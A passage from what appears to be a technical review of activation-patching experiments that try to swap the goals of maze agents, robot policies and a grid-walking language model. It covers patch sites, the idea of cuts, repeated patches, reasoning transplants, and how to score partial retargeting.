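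Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the eleven channels. Alternatively, raising one value per channel may only crudely imitate the pattern that real cheese produces. An interchange could help distinguish these explanations. The experimenter would move the cheese to the target square in the same maze, run the network, and copy all eleven channels in full. If the patched agent still responded less strongly than it does to real cheese, the missing influence would have to come from outside those channels.

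### Places the agent could not be sent

The edits worked best near the route from the agent's starting point to the top-right corner. The path probability fell as the target moved away from this route and was also lower in larger mazes. When an edit failed, the agent usually went to the top right, and in some mazes the edit didn't change the most probable path. Interchanges failed similarly when the activations came from mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, with the agent mostly going to the top right.

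A reader asked how often an edit could send the agent to the far corners of the largest mazes. A team member guessed in the forum discussion that it would work about 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, but they had not measured these rates.

Even when the target square was far from the route, the edits made the path to it more probable than it was for the unedited agent. Real cheese far from the corner also attracts this agent less, so some of the failures may reflect the agent's ordinary preferences. Comparing each edit with real cheese on the same square would show how many of them do.

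### A new goal or a false belief?

A commenter on the forum post asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation. The channel might instead encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is, in which case the edit gives the agent a false belief. Someone told that their keys are in the kitchen will walk there, but their goal is still to find their keys.

The cheese swap can be read the same way. The agent may be seeking cheese in both runs, and the experimenter changes only the cheese's location, so a successful swap transfers a location rather than a goal.

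Turner replied that changing the agent's belief about where the cheese is does count as retargeting its motivation. By "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant a part of the network's computation that attracts the agent to a region of the maze, one that moves with the cheese if there is any. He expects that all motivation will reduce to operations that don't look like motivation, and that this will feel strange at first.

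The team also argued, more specifically, that several of the channels seem to encourage the agent to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. The hand-made edits offer some support for this. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 had an effect only in certain parts of the maze. If the channels were copies of a single belief that fed into a single planner, we would expect their effects to be more alike.

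The reader accepted that motivation reduces to simpler operations but doubted that editing beliefs would give much control over a more capable agent. Once an agent makes complicated plans, there may be no belief that reliably leads it to, for example, put the red balls in the blue basket. Editing its values might work, if it has a separate part that holds them. Turner agreed that retargeting the search of a very capable AI is probably impractical. He was more interested in understanding how training produces motivations.

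Another of the team's experiments favours the belief reading. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and called the difference in activations the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector as the agent moved through the maze made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese at decision squares. The agent often behaved just as it did when the team removed the cheese from the maze. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, whereas subtracting a desire for cheese should work wherever the cheese is. Adding the vector had no effect on how often the agent sought cheese, which makes sense if the vector only represents the presence of cheese that the agent can already see.

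The edits and swaps probably changed where the agent looked for cheese. Turner's definition is consistent, but it implies that moving the real cheese also retargets the agent's motivation, and a goal swap is supposed to do more than moving the cheese does.

The activations may not have contained a cheese goal to swap. Training rewarded this agent only for reaching cheese, so its tendency to approach cheese could lie entirely in the weights that connect channel 55 to its moves. Those weights are the same in every run, so copying activations cannot transfer a goal that lies in the weights. The agent's choice between the cheese and the corner does vary, and the team had some success in changing it with a second vector. Adding the vector made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there.

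### An agent with four targets

An agent whose target changes during a game is a better subject for a goal swap. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes one that plays the game Heist. The agent collects a blue key, a green key and a red key, in that order, to open matching locks, and then takes a gem. The author trained a network with only 5 convolutional layers, and it mastered the game. The agent still preferred this order when there were no locks. With all four objects within reach, it took the blue key 93% of the time.

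The author first placed each of the four objects in turn at the same spot in a maze and compared the activations. The cheese agent had channels that tracked its one target, but this network used the same channels for all four objects. A channel's average activation was higher for some objects than for others. As the agent walked, the averages for different objects rose and fell almost in parallel, with mean correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in the two layers examined.

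The study also used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, to check whether the shared channels contained separate features for each object. The new features were shared among objects in the same way, so there seems to be no "green key channel" that an experimenter could copy.

If the level of activation indicates the target, raising or lowering that level might change the target. An experiment tested this in a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks, by adding the same number to every activation in a layer. In the table, conv2a is an early layer and conv4a is a late one.

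| Layer | Number added | Object and how often the agent collected it |
|---|---|---|
| conv4a | 0 | blue key, 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | green key, 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | red key, 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | red key, 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | gem, 12.2% |

The agent could still find its way around, though at extreme offsets it more often failed to collect anything. It was hard to make the agent choose the gem, and the best result was 50%, from offsets in the first layer.

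These offsets are hand-made edits rather than interchanges, because their values don't come from a source run. The author acknowledges that it is difficult to know in advance which number will lead to which object. The red key, for example, required a negative number in conv4a and a positive one in conv2a.

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* bases its explanation on the activations over a whole game. Strongly negative values mark the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects each object. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8. Adding a positive number to the activations therefore imitates a later stage of the game, when the agent already has the blue key and needs the green one.

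If this is right, it is again unclear whether the intervention changed the agent's goal or its belief. An agent that acts as if it already had the blue key may not have acquired a new preference for the green one. The explanation also doesn't cover why lowering the activations leads the agent to the red key, and the author is unsure of the reason.

The layout could be another problem. The author randomised where each object lay within its arm, but mentions shuffling objects between arms only for a later test. If the green key was always in the same arm during the offset trials, an offset that simply pulled the agent towards that arm would also have produced the 94%.

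### Clamping and the shuffle test

The author next set activations to zero in chosen regions of the maze, a technique called clamping. The walls and objects stayed the same, so the agent could still walk anywhere. With three of the four arms clamped, it went to the remaining arm 100% of the time. In one example, the edit made the agent walk to the green key instead of the blue one.

The edit acts on places, though its effect could easily be mistaken for a change of goal from blue to green. When the objects were shuffled between the arms, the same control as randomising the sides in the room with the red and blue objects, the agent avoided a clamped arm whatever object was there. In the example, the agent went to the green key because that key was in the only arm left open. Clamping 13 of the 32 channels was enough to repel the agent every time, and leaving out one of the 13 lowered the success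 rate by up to 25%.

Clamping also helps to choose between the paper's two interpretations of the negative values, that they mark places worth visiting or that they suppress future targets until the agent is ready for them. If they suppressed targets, removing that suppression should have made the clamped arms more attractive. The agent avoided those arms, which fits better with the values marking places worth visiting.

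The author also set one position in one channel to a chosen value, much like the +5.5 edit in channel 55. Different ranges of values sent the agent to different objects, which is some evidence that the size of an activation helps specify the target. However, most successful edits needed values well beyond the 99.9th percentile of the network's normal activations. The author cautions that such edits exploit structure in the weights and do not reproduce how the network normally operates.

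The author trusts clamping more because zero is within the normal range. That is reasonable, though a pattern of activations can be unnatural even when each value in it is ordinary. Most of these results also come from one saved version of one small network, and the details of individual channels changed during training.

The author made all of these edits by hand, so it is still unknown whether copying activations from a run where the agent is seeking the green key would make it seek that key in another layout. Probes identified the current target with 99.3% accuracy from a layer called conv3a, so that layer is a reasonable place to try this. Copying the whole layer would transfer information about the source maze's layout as well as the target. The experimenter could instead copy only each channel's average, by adding the same amount to all of the channel's base activations so that their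 average matches the source run's.

The base agent would be heading for the blue key, and the source agent, which already has that key, would be heading for a green key in a different arm. If the averages encode the target, the patched agent should go to the green key's position in the base maze. The averages also depend on how much of the maze the agent still has to visit, so the experiment needs a control swap from a source run in which the agent is still heading for the blue key but has fewer places left to visit. After this swap, the patched agent should continue towards the blue key.

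## Choosing the layer, position and time step to patch

A maze solver takes in one image per move, so a patch site is a layer and some channels. A language model, or a robot policy built on one, has activations for every token at every layer, and it adds tokens as it generates its answer, so there are many more places to patch. A goal swap that works well at one layer can have no effect a few layers later.

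### How an instruction reaches the action

Most language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a list of activations, called the residual stream, which every layer updates. Part of each update comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions. In most language models, attention can use information from earlier positions but not later ones. The model predicts the next token from the final activations at the last position.

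Suppose the instruction is "pick up the banana". At first, only the activations for "banana" depend on which fruit the instruction names. Over the next layers, attention carries the goal to later positions and combines it with the camera image. By the late layers, the last position holds what the model needs to choose an action, so patching the activations for "banana" that late makes little difference. A patch can also cover too few positions, leaving copies of the original goal elsewhere that still determine the action. And its effect may not last, because the model draws on the original instruction again when it generates the next token.

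*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* traces this route in three robot policies: MolmoBot, MolmoAct2 and π0.5. Each is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. A language model processes the images and the instruction, and a separate network, the action expert, turns the result into a trajectory for the arm. The scenes contain two objects, such as an apple and a banana, and the team could exchange their places. This gave three kinds of pair:

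| Pair | Instruction | Layout | If the site carries the object's identity | If the site carries the target's location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | changes | changes | arm changes target | arm keeps its target |
| B | changes | stays the same | arm changes target | arm changes target |
| C | stays the same | changes | arm keeps its target | arm changes target |

In pair A the two changes cancel out, so both runs reach for the same place. The team scored each patch by how far it shifted the arm's trajectory τ towards a reference, the trajectory the robot follows when someone simply asks for the other object in the base scene:

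E = ⟨τ_patched − τ_base, τ_reference − τ_base⟩ / ‖τ_reference − τ_base‖²

A score of 0 means no shift in that direction, and 1 means the patch moved the trajectory all the way.

Patching the noun in the early layers changed the target in pairs A and B, so those activations carry the object's identity. Patching the text tokens in deeper layers changed the target in B and C, as expected if those activations carry the object's location. At the connections into the action expert, patches in pair A never shifted the trajectory by more than 0.022, so by that stage only the location seems to matter. The choice of layer therefore determines which variable the experimenter swaps. A late patch may redirect the robot reliably and still copy a location rather than a goal, and results from pair B, the most natural pair to build, can't distinguish the two.

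Which positions to patch depends on the direction of attention. In pair B, the two images are identical. MolmoBot and MolmoAct2 process the image before the instruction, and their image positions can't attend to later positions, so patching them replaces activations with identical ones. In π0.5, attention runs in both directions, so the image positions also carry information about the instruction, and patching them at intermediate layers redirects the arm.

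The number of connections patched also matters. Patching one connection into the action expert of π0.5 achieved a little over 35% of the full shift at best, while patching three neighbouring connections achieved over 70%. In MolmoBot, one connection achieved over 50% and three achieved close to 70%. But patching a few token positions may be enough. At layer 18 of MolmoAct2, patching four well-chosen tokens kept 89% of the effect of patching all the text.

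### Patches that amount to a new input

If a narrow patch fails, patching more layers, positions or time steps can help. A wide enough patch always works, but its success doesn't show where the goal is.

Tanyel and Ayvaz give the exact condition. They call a site C a cut if the output depends only on the activations at C and on things that are the same in both runs, such as the weights, the position numbers and the rules about which positions may draw on which. For any cut,

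N(b; C ← C(s)) = N(s).

The patched network gives exactly the output it would give on the source input. The proof is short. Everything after the cut depends on the activations there and on things the two runs share, and after the patch those activations are the source run's, so the output must be as well. Tanyel and Ayvaz name two kinds of site that always qualify:

- Every position of one layer, if each layer draws only on the layer before it and the two inputs have the same length, aligned positions and the same padding (filler tokens).
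- The readout, meaning the last layer's output at the last position.

Patching a single position in the middle of the network usually doesn't replace everything the output depends on, because the output also draws on the positions around it. Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this with a movie review in which two words differ between the runs. Patching either word alone at layer 2 moved the model's answer about half as far as patching the whole layer. A partial patch can also score above 100%. At two layers of the language model Pythia-410m, patching both words restored about 120% of the effect of changing the whole input. Because a mixture of two runs can push the output further than the source input does, a score near 100% from a partial patch doesn't show that the site carries everything the output depends on.

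Patching all layers at the tokens that differ is also a cut, by the general definition. Suppose two prompts differ in only one word, and each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Positions before the word have the same activations in both runs, and the patch gives the word the source run's activations at every layer. The next position starts from the same token in both runs, and at each layer it draws only on positions that already match the source run, so it matches too. The same holds for every later position, up to the output, so the patch has the same effect as replacing the word in the prompt with the one from the source prompt.

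This explains much of what Arghal and colleagues found in GPT-OSS-20B, the grid-walking language model. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. These patches were at layer 7, 15 or 23, and they covered the whole grid, only the changed squares, or the tokens just before or just after the model's reasoning. Patching all layers always changed the move, although the paper's main text restricts this result to patches on the grid tokens and the token just before the action.

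Both of those successes were close to guaranteed. The first patch is equivalent to giving the model the other grid, except for any reasoning it has already written. The second patch includes the readout, so it copies the finished answer. The 144 control swaps were all stable, but they can't rule out this copying, because copying an answer changes nothing when both runs have the same one.

The failed single-layer patches are more informative, but they cover only three layers. Information about the goal might have moved out of the grid tokens before layer 7, or the later positions might combine information from the grid at many layers. Patching windows of neighbouring layers, and widening them until the move changes, would help distinguish these possibilities.

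Cuts are most misleading when both runs share one scene, because repeating the source agent's own move then gets a perfect score.

### A robot with ten tasks in one scene

In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) tested when a patch comes too late and when it wears off. They used OpenVLA, a VLA with 7 billion weights, on ten simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove. All ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction determines the goal. The simulator checked all ten goals at every step, and the first one to hold for five steps counted as the goal the robot had carried out. Without a patch, the robot completed 78% of its tasks.

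To find promising sites, Srivastava and Aqlan took single camera frames from one task and ran the model on each frame twice, once with that task's instruction and once with another task's instruction of equal length. They patched a group of positions and measured how far the model's preference for its first action token moved towards the other instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1. Patching the instruction tokens scored 0.94 at layer 8, 0.69 at layer 12 and 0.18 from layer 16 onward. Patching the last token of the prompt scored 0.04 at layer 8 and 0.77 from layer 16 onward. Between layers 12 and 16, most of the information that determines the first action token moves from the instruction tokens to the last token of the prompt.

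Although the last prompt token at layer 16 looks like a good site, the robot reached the other goal in 0 of 18 rollouts (complete attempts at a task) when Srivastava and Aqlan patched it. OpenVLA generates each movement as a short series of tokens, one for each component of the action, and the last prompt token produces only the first of them. Srivastava and Aqlan patched that token once, while the model processed the prompt. The first component moved 0.95 of the way to its value under the other instruction, and none of the other five moved by more than 0.04.

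The one-time patch stops working within a single movement. When the model generates the second action token, it computes new activations for it layer by layer, and attention brings in the original instruction. By layer 16, the new token has picked up the original goal in the same way the last prompt token did. Most of the movement therefore follows the original goal, but one component comes from a different task.

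Patching all the text positions once at layer 16 also redirected 0 of 18 rollouts. This is consistent with the result about cuts, because the equivalence between patching every position of a layer and changing the input holds only for the first action token. Later action tokens are new positions that the patch doesn't cover. The model also stores the prompt's activations at every layer, and those below layer 16 still come from the original instruction. The model uses these to compute each new token.

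Repeating the patch solves this. Srivastava and Aqlan overwrote the activations at every action token with those from a run that had the other instruction but the same camera frame and preceding action tokens.

| Positions patched | Layer | Rollouts redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tokens, adding a fixed vector | 8 | 12 of 18 |
| Instruction tokens, copying activations | 8 | 12 of 18 |
| Last prompt token, once | 16 | 0 of 18 |
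| All text positions, once | 16 | 0 of 18 |
| Every action token | 16 | 7 of 18 |
| Every action token | 24 | 15 of 18 |

The repeated patch probably works better at layer 24 than at layer 16 because the action tokens have fewer remaining layers in which to draw on the original instruction. Without patching, the robot succeeds 78% of the time, so it would complete about 14 of 18 tasks if given the other instruction directly. The 15 of 18 it completes with the patch therefore leaves little room for improvement.

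The result doesn't show that the goal is at layer 24. Patching every action token at the last layer would copy the source run's finished movement exactly, because the model reads the movement from those positions. Layer 24 is three quarters of the way through the 32-layer model, so patching there may already copy much of the movement. Because the source run uses the same camera frame, the copied movement is right for the other goal whether the patched activations carry a goal, a location or motor commands.

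The fixed vector at layer 8 is better evidence. Srivastava and Aqlan computed it from other episodes, as the average difference between the two instructions' activations at each instruction token, so it can't contain the right movement for the current frame. A single edit is enough because information about the goal passes from the instruction tokens to the action tokens mostly after layer 8, when the edit is already in place. The vector moved every component of the action at least 0.90 of the way.

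Even so, editing the instruction tokens at an early layer is much like retyping the instruction. The vector may represent the words rather than a goal, and because the scene never changes, it might also represent a location. To separate the words from the goal, paraphrases that the robot follows would be better source instructions than ones containing "not", which OpenVLA doesn't follow. When told not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 95 of 120 rollouts and stalled in the other 25.

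### What 0 of 18 can rule out

A patch that never worked in 18 rollouts might still work sometimes. If it had a 10% chance of redirecting each rollout, the chance of seeing no successes in 18 would be 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%. Srivastava and Aqlan give a 95% confidence interval for the success rate that reaches 18%.

Even this is somewhat optimistic, because it treats the 18 rollouts as independent. They come from three pairs of tasks, each run in both directions from three starting states. Task pairs can differ enormously in how easily the robot is redirected. In a separate experiment with six other pairs, the team changed the robot's instruction partway through, and the share of rollouts that followed the new instruction ranged from 0 of 24 to 24 of 24 depending on the pair. If one of the three patched pairs was nearly impossible to redirect, we can learn little about the patch from its six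 failures.

Pooling the results helps a little. The team tried fixed vectors and one-time patches at layers 12 to 20, and none worked in 158 rollouts. The same kind of interval for 0 of 158 has an upper limit of only about 2.4%. But the pooled results cover several different edits, so one of them could still work occasionally.

The comparison between sites is more reliable. Patching every action token at layer 24 got the robot to the other goal in 15 of 18 attempts, while patching the last prompt token at layer 16 did so in 0 of 18. That gap is far too large to be luck, so patching at layer 24 clearly works better. The one-time patch at layer 16 still moved the first component of the action almost completely.

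The same caution applies to an earlier patching check on OpenVLA. *STAGE* (2026) reports patching a single layer, also layer 16, on 100 examples that swapped the target. The patch moved the action towards the source run's action in only 37% of them, and the average distance between the two actions rose slightly, from 1.290 to 1.344. The paper treats this as a sign of weak transfer and does not conclude that the robot ignores what the layer represents. Given what happens in OpenVLA between layers 12 and 16, a patch at one layer could easily have been too late or too narrow.

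### One movement against a whole episode

Scoring a single movement takes little compute, but the score can be a very poor predictor of what the robot will do. The scale Srivastava and Aqlan used to find sites covers only the first action token. On that score alone, the last prompt token at layer 16 would rank among the best sites in the network.

Scoring every component is safer, but still not enough. The team also built a fixed vector for each position in the action and added it at that position. On single frames, these vectors moved the components between 0.47 and 1.00 of the way to the other instruction's values. In closed loop, where the robot acts step by step and sees the results, no rollout reached the other goal, possibly because the team computed the vectors from frames of ordinary episodes. A robot that moves halfway towards one object and halfway towards another soon reaches physical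 positions that don't occur in those episodes, where the vectors may not work.

### Repeating the patch through an episode

OpenVLA chooses each movement from the current camera frame and the instruction, with no memory of earlier steps. Patching only the first time step would therefore change one movement, and at the next step the robot would follow the original instruction again. To swap the goal of such an agent, the experimenter has to patch every step and decide where the source activations for each step come from.

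Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded a robot's activations during one task and wrote them into an episode of another task at every time step. When they did this at layers 16 and 17 of the action expert in π0.5, the robot's movements followed the source task 99.6% of the time, excluding near-ties. On a real arm, the patched robot did the source task in 26 of 26 rollouts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It did so in only 1 of 97 rollouts in total when there was no patch or a random patch of the same size.

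The recorded activations had carried a movement from one episode into another, although those figures could be mistaken for a nearly perfect goal swap. The team showed this by moving the source task's object 10–15 cm from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials the patched arm went to the old position, where it closed its gripper on nothing or picked up whichever block was there. The unpatched robot went to the object's new position.

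The alternative is to recompute the source run on the current frame at every step, as Srivastava and Aqlan did for the action tokens. This keeps the copied activations up to date, but in effect it runs a second robot with the other instruction and copies its results into the first. The base run contributes less when the patch is made at a later layer, so neither kind of repeated patch is good evidence of a goal if it is applied late in the network. However, Grant and colleagues report that editing the language-model side at the instruction positions restored the choice of task in four of five robot policies when the instruction was missing, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not.

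A patch that starts partway through an episode may fail because the robot can no longer switch goals, for example after it has grasped the wrong object. When Srivastava and Aqlan changed OpenVLA's written instruction during a rollout, the robot followed the new instruction only 35% of the time, and less often when the change came later. More than half of the rollouts stalled. A patch that starts at step 50 should therefore be compared with a new instruction given at step 50.

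The effect of a one-time edit often lasts much longer in text. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that steering a model (adding a chosen vector to its activations) briefly at the start of an answer, sometimes at a single token, often has much of the effect of steering throughout. The paper leaves open whether the edit changes a lasting internal state or whether the words the model has already written carry the effect forward.

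Much of a patch's effect on later text probably comes through the words it makes the model write. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), steering made a model begin its answer to a maths problem with "Let" instead of a number, an opening that naturally leads to a worked explanation. Steering had less effect the later it was applied. *VERS* (2026) isolates the effect of edits that stay in the model's stored activations. All later tokens draw on its edits at paragraph breaks, but across 1.93 million tokens these edits changed the later tokens' probabilities very little.

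Edits to stored activations can still have a large effect if later tokens take the goal from those activations rather than from somewhere the edit doesn't reach. The method in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) changes activations at only a few prompt tokens, and it works mainly through what later tokens take from them. OpenVLA's instruction tokens at layer 8 are a similar case.

### When the agent writes down its reasoning

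Reasoning in text before acting creates another route around a patch. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied this in GPT-OSS-20B, on a 9×9 grid where the agent must fetch a key to open a door. They stopped the model at various points in its reasoning and forced it to choose a move.

Their patches covered the last 12 tokens of reasoning before the forced choice. They had good reason to look there, since a probe could predict from those activations how decided the model was. The results were poor:

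- Steering towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, exactly as often as a random direction of the same size.
- Copying a few directions from another run never produced the intended move.
- Copying the whole 12-token window changed the move in 25.0% of cases and produced the source run's move in 20.8%, at the best layer tested.

When patching the whole window changed the move, the new move matched the source run's about five times in six. Random changes would have matched only about a third of the time, since there are three other moves. The window therefore carries some information about the choice of move, though picking the best layer somewhat inflates the 20.8%.

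Okcu and colleagues also transplanted the reasoning as text. They took the prompt from one decision and added the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning from a source run that had led to a different move. The model then gave the source run's move an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the prompt's original move 0.13 to 0.17. With 90% of the reasoning, the source run's move was the model's first choice in 68.9% of pairs. Adding a single sentence, in which the model seems to double-check and names its second-favourite move as the correct one, switched the choice in every case where the model was less than 70% confident, and in 62.5% of cases where it was at least 95% confident. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases.

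The difference in scale probably explains most of this contrast. A typical chain of reasoning was 1,480 tokens long, and the model's preferred move usually settled about halfway through. A patch on the last 12 tokens comes hundreds of tokens after that point, and the forced answer can still draw on everything the model wrote earlier. Transplanting the text replaces the whole chain at every layer. Because this changes the input, it shows that the written reasoning strongly influences the move, but it doesn't locate anything inside the network.

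These swaps also replace a move rather than a goal. The grid layout, including the positions of the key, the door and the goal square, was the same in every run, and the runs differed mainly in where the agent stood and what it had already done. A probe for how decided a model is also may not identify the activations that determine what it decides. Okcu and colleagues caution that the window might still matter, since they tested only some layers and edits and knew of no steering direction that works on this model.

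When swapping a reasoning model's goal, it is better to patch before the reasoning starts and let the model write new reasoning. If the old reasoning stays in the context, its plan for the old goal can counteract the patch.

### Sweeping sites and confirming the choice

A full sweep takes a lot of compute. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out that each layer and position needs its own forward pass. With 32 layers and a 20-token instruction, that is 640 passes for every pair of inputs, before trying any combinations. The study of MolmoBot, MolmoAct2 and π0.5 used more than 775,000 patches. A practical procedure starts with a coarse sweep and leaves closed-loop tests until the end.

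1. **List the routes.** Note where the goal enters, which positions can draw on it, and which tokens the model generates afterwards, including any reasoning. Then identify the cuts. A cut is useless as a finding but useful as a test of the code, because patching it must reproduce the source run's output exactly.
2. **Sweep groups of positions.** Patch the instruction tokens, the rest of the prompt, the last prompt token and the generated tokens as four groups, at every fourth layer. In a 32-layer model this takes 32 patches per pair. Look for layers where the effect moves from one group to another, as it did between layers 12 and 16 in OpenVLA.
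3. **Refine around those layers.** Try single layers and then windows of three. Also patch positions in combination, because a copy of the goal elsewhere can hide a site's effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz measure each position both alone and by what it adds to a patch of one other region in the same layer.
4. **Score the whole action.** Include every component, and use pairs in which the layout differs as well as the goal, together with control swaps. Otherwise the sweep will favour late sites that carry a location or a finished movement.
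5. **Fix the choice.** Settle the layer, positions, time steps and strength of the patch before running any of the final tests.
6. **Test in closed loop on fresh cases.** Use new starting states and, if possible, new pairs of goals. For comparison, run the agent with no patch, with a random patch of the same size, and with the source run's instruction given in the ordinary way.

Fresh cases matter because the best of many noisy results is usually partly luck. Suppose a patch works 5% of the time at each of 96 sites, and the experimenter runs 18 independent rollouts per site. There is about a 65% chance that the patch will redirect four or more rollouts at one or more sites, an apparent success rate of at least 22%. In new rollouts at those sites, the patch would still succeed only around 5% of the time. Srivastava and Aqlan mostly kept the two stages apart, computing their steering vectors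 from starting states numbered below 40 and testing on states 45 to 47, although some of their vectors included the test states.

The number of final rollouts should depend on how low a success rate you need to rule out if the patch fails. No successes in 18 rollouts is consistent with a true success rate of up to 18%, while no successes in 100 is consistent with a rate of less than 4%. Spreading the rollouts over many pairs of goals is more informative than repeating a few pairs.

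In the study of the three robot policies, a closed-loop test supported a site found by patching single movements. The team patched only at the first time step, when both objects were in view and the arm was in the same position in both runs. To check that the chosen layers mattered later in the task, they cut MolmoBot's 36 connections to the action expert down to one and trained the model further. With only layer 24, the layer identified by patching, average success over 3,000 simulated episodes was 44.5%, close to the original 46.9%. With only layer 12, it was 17.8%. This confirms that layer 24 supplies most of the information needed to control the arm throughout a task. The team did not test in closed loop whether swapping layer 24's activations would send the arm to a different object and keep it on course until it got there.

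## Measuring partial retargeting and finding its cause

Suppose a patched robot reaches the source goal in 44 of 100 closed-loop rollouts. The patch might work perfectly in some situations and fail in others, or it might make the source goal more likely in every rollout without guaranteeing it. The robot might also have reached the source goal in some of those 44 rollouts without the patch.

### Four outcomes to count separately

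A single success rate lumps together failures with different causes. Sorting every rollout into one of four groups keeps them apart:

- **Source goal reached:** the swap retargeted the agent.
- **Base goal reached:** the original goal still controls the agent.
- **Another goal reached:** the agent is still competent, but it went somewhere neither run called for.
- **No goal reached:** the agent stalled, wandered off or stopped between two objects.

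The experimenter has to decide beforehand what counts as reaching a goal. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried counting the first object the gripper touched as the goal reached in *MANIPSCOPE*, a benchmark that tests whether simulated robots follow instructions. In 21 successful episodes the robot touched a wrong object first, but in 15 of them that object moved less than 5 cm, so the robot had probably only brushed against it. Requiring the object to move at least 5 cm excludes these 15 contacts, but this rule can't score a task like pressing a bell.

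The share of runs in which the action changed is easier to compute, but as with the cheese swaps, it doesn't measure retargeting. Even an ordinary change of instruction can alter an agent's movements without directing them to the new target. Li and colleagues asked twelve robot policies for a red block and then for a blue one. In nine of them, changing the colour word altered the first motion roughly three or more times as much as repeating the run did. The team then swapped the positions of the two blocks as well as changing the colour word, so that the requested block was in the same place as before. A robot that heads for the named colour should then move as it did originally, but only one policy, LingBot-VA, fully did so.

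### A recovery score with two floors

The natural yardstick for a patch is the effect of changing the input itself, for instance by asking for the blue block in the base scene. If s is the share of rollouts that reach the source goal, the recovery score is

R = (s_patched − s_unpatched) / (s_input − s_unpatched).

Suppose the unpatched robot ends up with blue in 4 of 100 rollouts when told to fetch red, and in 84 when told to fetch blue. If the patched robot gets blue in 44, then R = (44 − 4)/(84 − 4) = 50%. The subtraction removes successes that would have happened without the patch. Because of the division, the robot's ordinary failures don't count against the patch, which matters for agents like the cheese seeker that often ignore real cheese.

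A control swap gives a second baseline, in addition to the unpatched rate. Suppose the experimenter copies activations from a different run that also had red as its goal, and the robot gets blue in 10 rollouts. Patching alone then scores (10 − 4)/80 = 7.5%, perhaps because the disturbance sometimes makes the robot run into the blue block by accident. The 50% should appear next to this 7.5%. If s_input is barely higher than s_unpatched, the score is close to meaningless, because one or two lucky rollouts can double it.

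Very different patterns can also produce the same average score. Suppose the red and blue blocks are 20 cm apart, and the experimenter scores each rollout by where the gripper ends up between red (0) and blue (1).

| | Swap A | Swap B |
|---|---|---|
| Score in each of 100 rollouts | 0.5 in all of them | 1 in 50, 0 in 50 |
| Average score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Source goal reached | 0 | 50 |
| Base goal reached | 0 | 50 |
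| No goal reached | 100 | 0 |

After swap A, the gripper always closes on empty table. Something else in the network is probably still steering the gripper towards red, so patching more sites is a sensible next step. Swap B transfers the goal either completely or not at all, so the experimenter should look for what distinguishes the two sets of 50 rollouts.

When an agent chooses between separate moves, a patch can partly shift its preference without changing its move. Suppose a language model scores the move towards red 4 points above the move towards blue, and changing the cue shifts this comparison by 8 points. A patch with 40% of that effect shifts it by 3.2 points and changes no moves, while one with 60% shifts it by 4.8 points and changes every move. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend continuous measures when searching for sites to patch, and they trust the difference between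 the two scores most. They also warn that a patch that merely damages the model tends to flatten its preferences, which shrinks red's lead and looks like movement towards blue. Checking whether blue's own probability has risen guards against this mistake.

### Changed movements without a clear change of target

Li and colleagues measured both kinds of effect in Motus, a robot policy that predicts a few frames of video along with its next 16 commands. They wanted to know whether the goal influences the action through the predicted video. The scene had a red, a blue and a green block. They used 20 starting arrangements, each with two instructions (red or blue) and two layouts (the original and one with the red and blue blocks swapped), which gives 80 conditions.

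In each condition, the source run had the other instruction but the same images, robot state and random noise. The patch covered 120 tokens that represent the near future. It replaced what the action part of the network reads from these tokens, at all 30 layers and at all ten steps in which Motus refines its output. The team then calculated where the commands would move the robot's two hands and measured the shift in preference:

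Δ = average over 16 commands of [(D_base − D_source) with the patch − (D_base − D_source) without it],

where D_base and D_source are the distances from each block to the nearer hand. A positive value means a relative shift towards the source run's block, though a hand that only backs away from the base run's block also produces one.

| What the team changed | Change in joint commands (radians) | Shift towards the source block (mm) | 95% interval (mm) |
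|---|---|---|---|
| The whole instruction | 0.096 | 2.529 | 0.734 to 5.339 |
| Predicted future | 0.030 | 0.560 | −0.019 to 1.299 |
| Predicted future, at half strength | 0.010 | 0.041 | −0.190 to 0.257 |
| Predicted future, scrambled | 0.003 | 0.048 | −0.041 to 0.162 |

Writing the original values back changed nothing, which confirms that the code worked. The scrambled patch was about as large as the real one but had a tenth of the effect on the commands, so the content of the activations matters. The real patch recovered 31% of the instruction's effect on the commands and 22% of its effect on the preference. The patch clearly changed what the robot would do. But the interval for the preference runs from slightly below zero to about half of the instruction's average effect, so the patch may or may not have moved the robot towards the other goal.

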